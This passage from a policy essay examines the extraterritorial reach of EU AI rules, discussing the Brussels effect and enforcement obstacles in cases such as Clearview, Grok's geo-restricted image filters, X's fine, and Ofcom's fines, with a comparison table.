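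Even this has gaps. The Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is a fair description of Clearview's business. But if Clearview doesn't sell in the EU and nobody uses its results there, it can argue that the ban doesn't apply. The ban may therefore not reach the best-known company engaged in this practice, even though European lawmakers clearly stated their values on it.

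Companies sometimes follow EU rules in countries where the EU has no power to enforce them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. On her account, it happens when the EU market is too large to give up, the EU has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, the rules protect consumers who can't easily move elsewhere, and making two versions of a product costs a company more than making one. Governments outside the EU may then copy the rules, partly because their exporters already comply.

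AI features vary a lot in how far they meet the last of Bradford's conditions. Since 2 December, EU rules have also required older generative AI systems to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). A company may well build this into its model once and leave it on everywhere, because files cross borders. But a company can limit a filter to certain countries. When X restricted Grok in January, it said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis where such pictures were illegal. Because X could tell where its users were, a woman in a country without such a law got less protection from the EU's rules than Bradford's theory might suggest.

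Where the effect does work, people outside Europe live under rules they had no part in making. A Kenyan who uses an American chatbot can't vote for the European Parliament or join a European standards committee. The EU's defenders correctly reply that it regulates only its own market and that companies choose to extend the rules to Kenya, but this shows only that the companies consented. Market power is also no evidence that a rule is right. China has a huge market too, and few Europeans would accept "socialist core values" in their chatbots just because a company found it cheaper to train one model for everybody.

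The objection is strong when a rule restricts what Kenyans may do, or when a company keeps a useful product from them because compliance costs too much. It is weak when the rule only stops the company from harming them, such as by generating fake nudes of them, since the company had no right to do that. It is weaker still when Europeans are the people at risk. An Italian whose face is in Clearview's database didn't choose to deal with an American company, and Italy's regulator isn't imposing Italian values on New York by asking the company to delete her picture. The company's decision affects her, and that is a better reason for Italian jurisdiction than the size of the European market.

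### What the parties disagreed about

The cases can be sorted by what stood in the way of enforcement.

| Case | Values | Legal scope | Cost and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI convention | Little open disagreement | Governments choose how to cover companies | Governments lose little by waiting to ratify |
| Grok | Little about the images; more about decency and who is responsible | Whether the law covers xAI and whether Grok is part of X | Spending on safety; American support for X |
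| X's €120 million fine | American complaints of censorship | Whether the EU may fine an American company | X has changed its service but wants to avoid the fine |
| Clearview | Whether police searches justify copying everyone's face | Whether European law applies to a company with no office there | Regulators can't reach its assets |
| Small sites that Ofcom fined | A few object on principle | Foreign courts may not recognise the fines | Finding the owners can cost more than the fine |

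Disagreement about values is seldom the main obstacle in these cases, and in most of them better drafting or more power to collect fines would help whatever people believed. But the cases probably understate its importance, because regulators tend to start with conduct that nearly everyone condemns. Vergnolle asks what the EU can hope to do about contested harms, such as disinformation, if it can't act against images of child abuse. A government that ordered an American company to stop its chatbot from telling gay teenagers to accept themselves would face every obstacle in the table, and the company's staff and most of its customers would also think the order was wrong.

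Shared values matter most when one government needs another's help. Most countries will extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both places. Britain and the United States both punish publishing fake intimate images of someone without their consent, so a British prosecutor could probably meet that test for a man in Texas who had done this to a woman in Leeds, but a Malaysian prosecutor who accused him only of indecency probably couldn't. Under a 2005 agreement, EU countries also collect many of each other's fines. A wider group of countries could start with fines for the few things that all its members already punish, which would leave companies like the ones Ofcom is pursuing with fewer places to keep their money out of reach.
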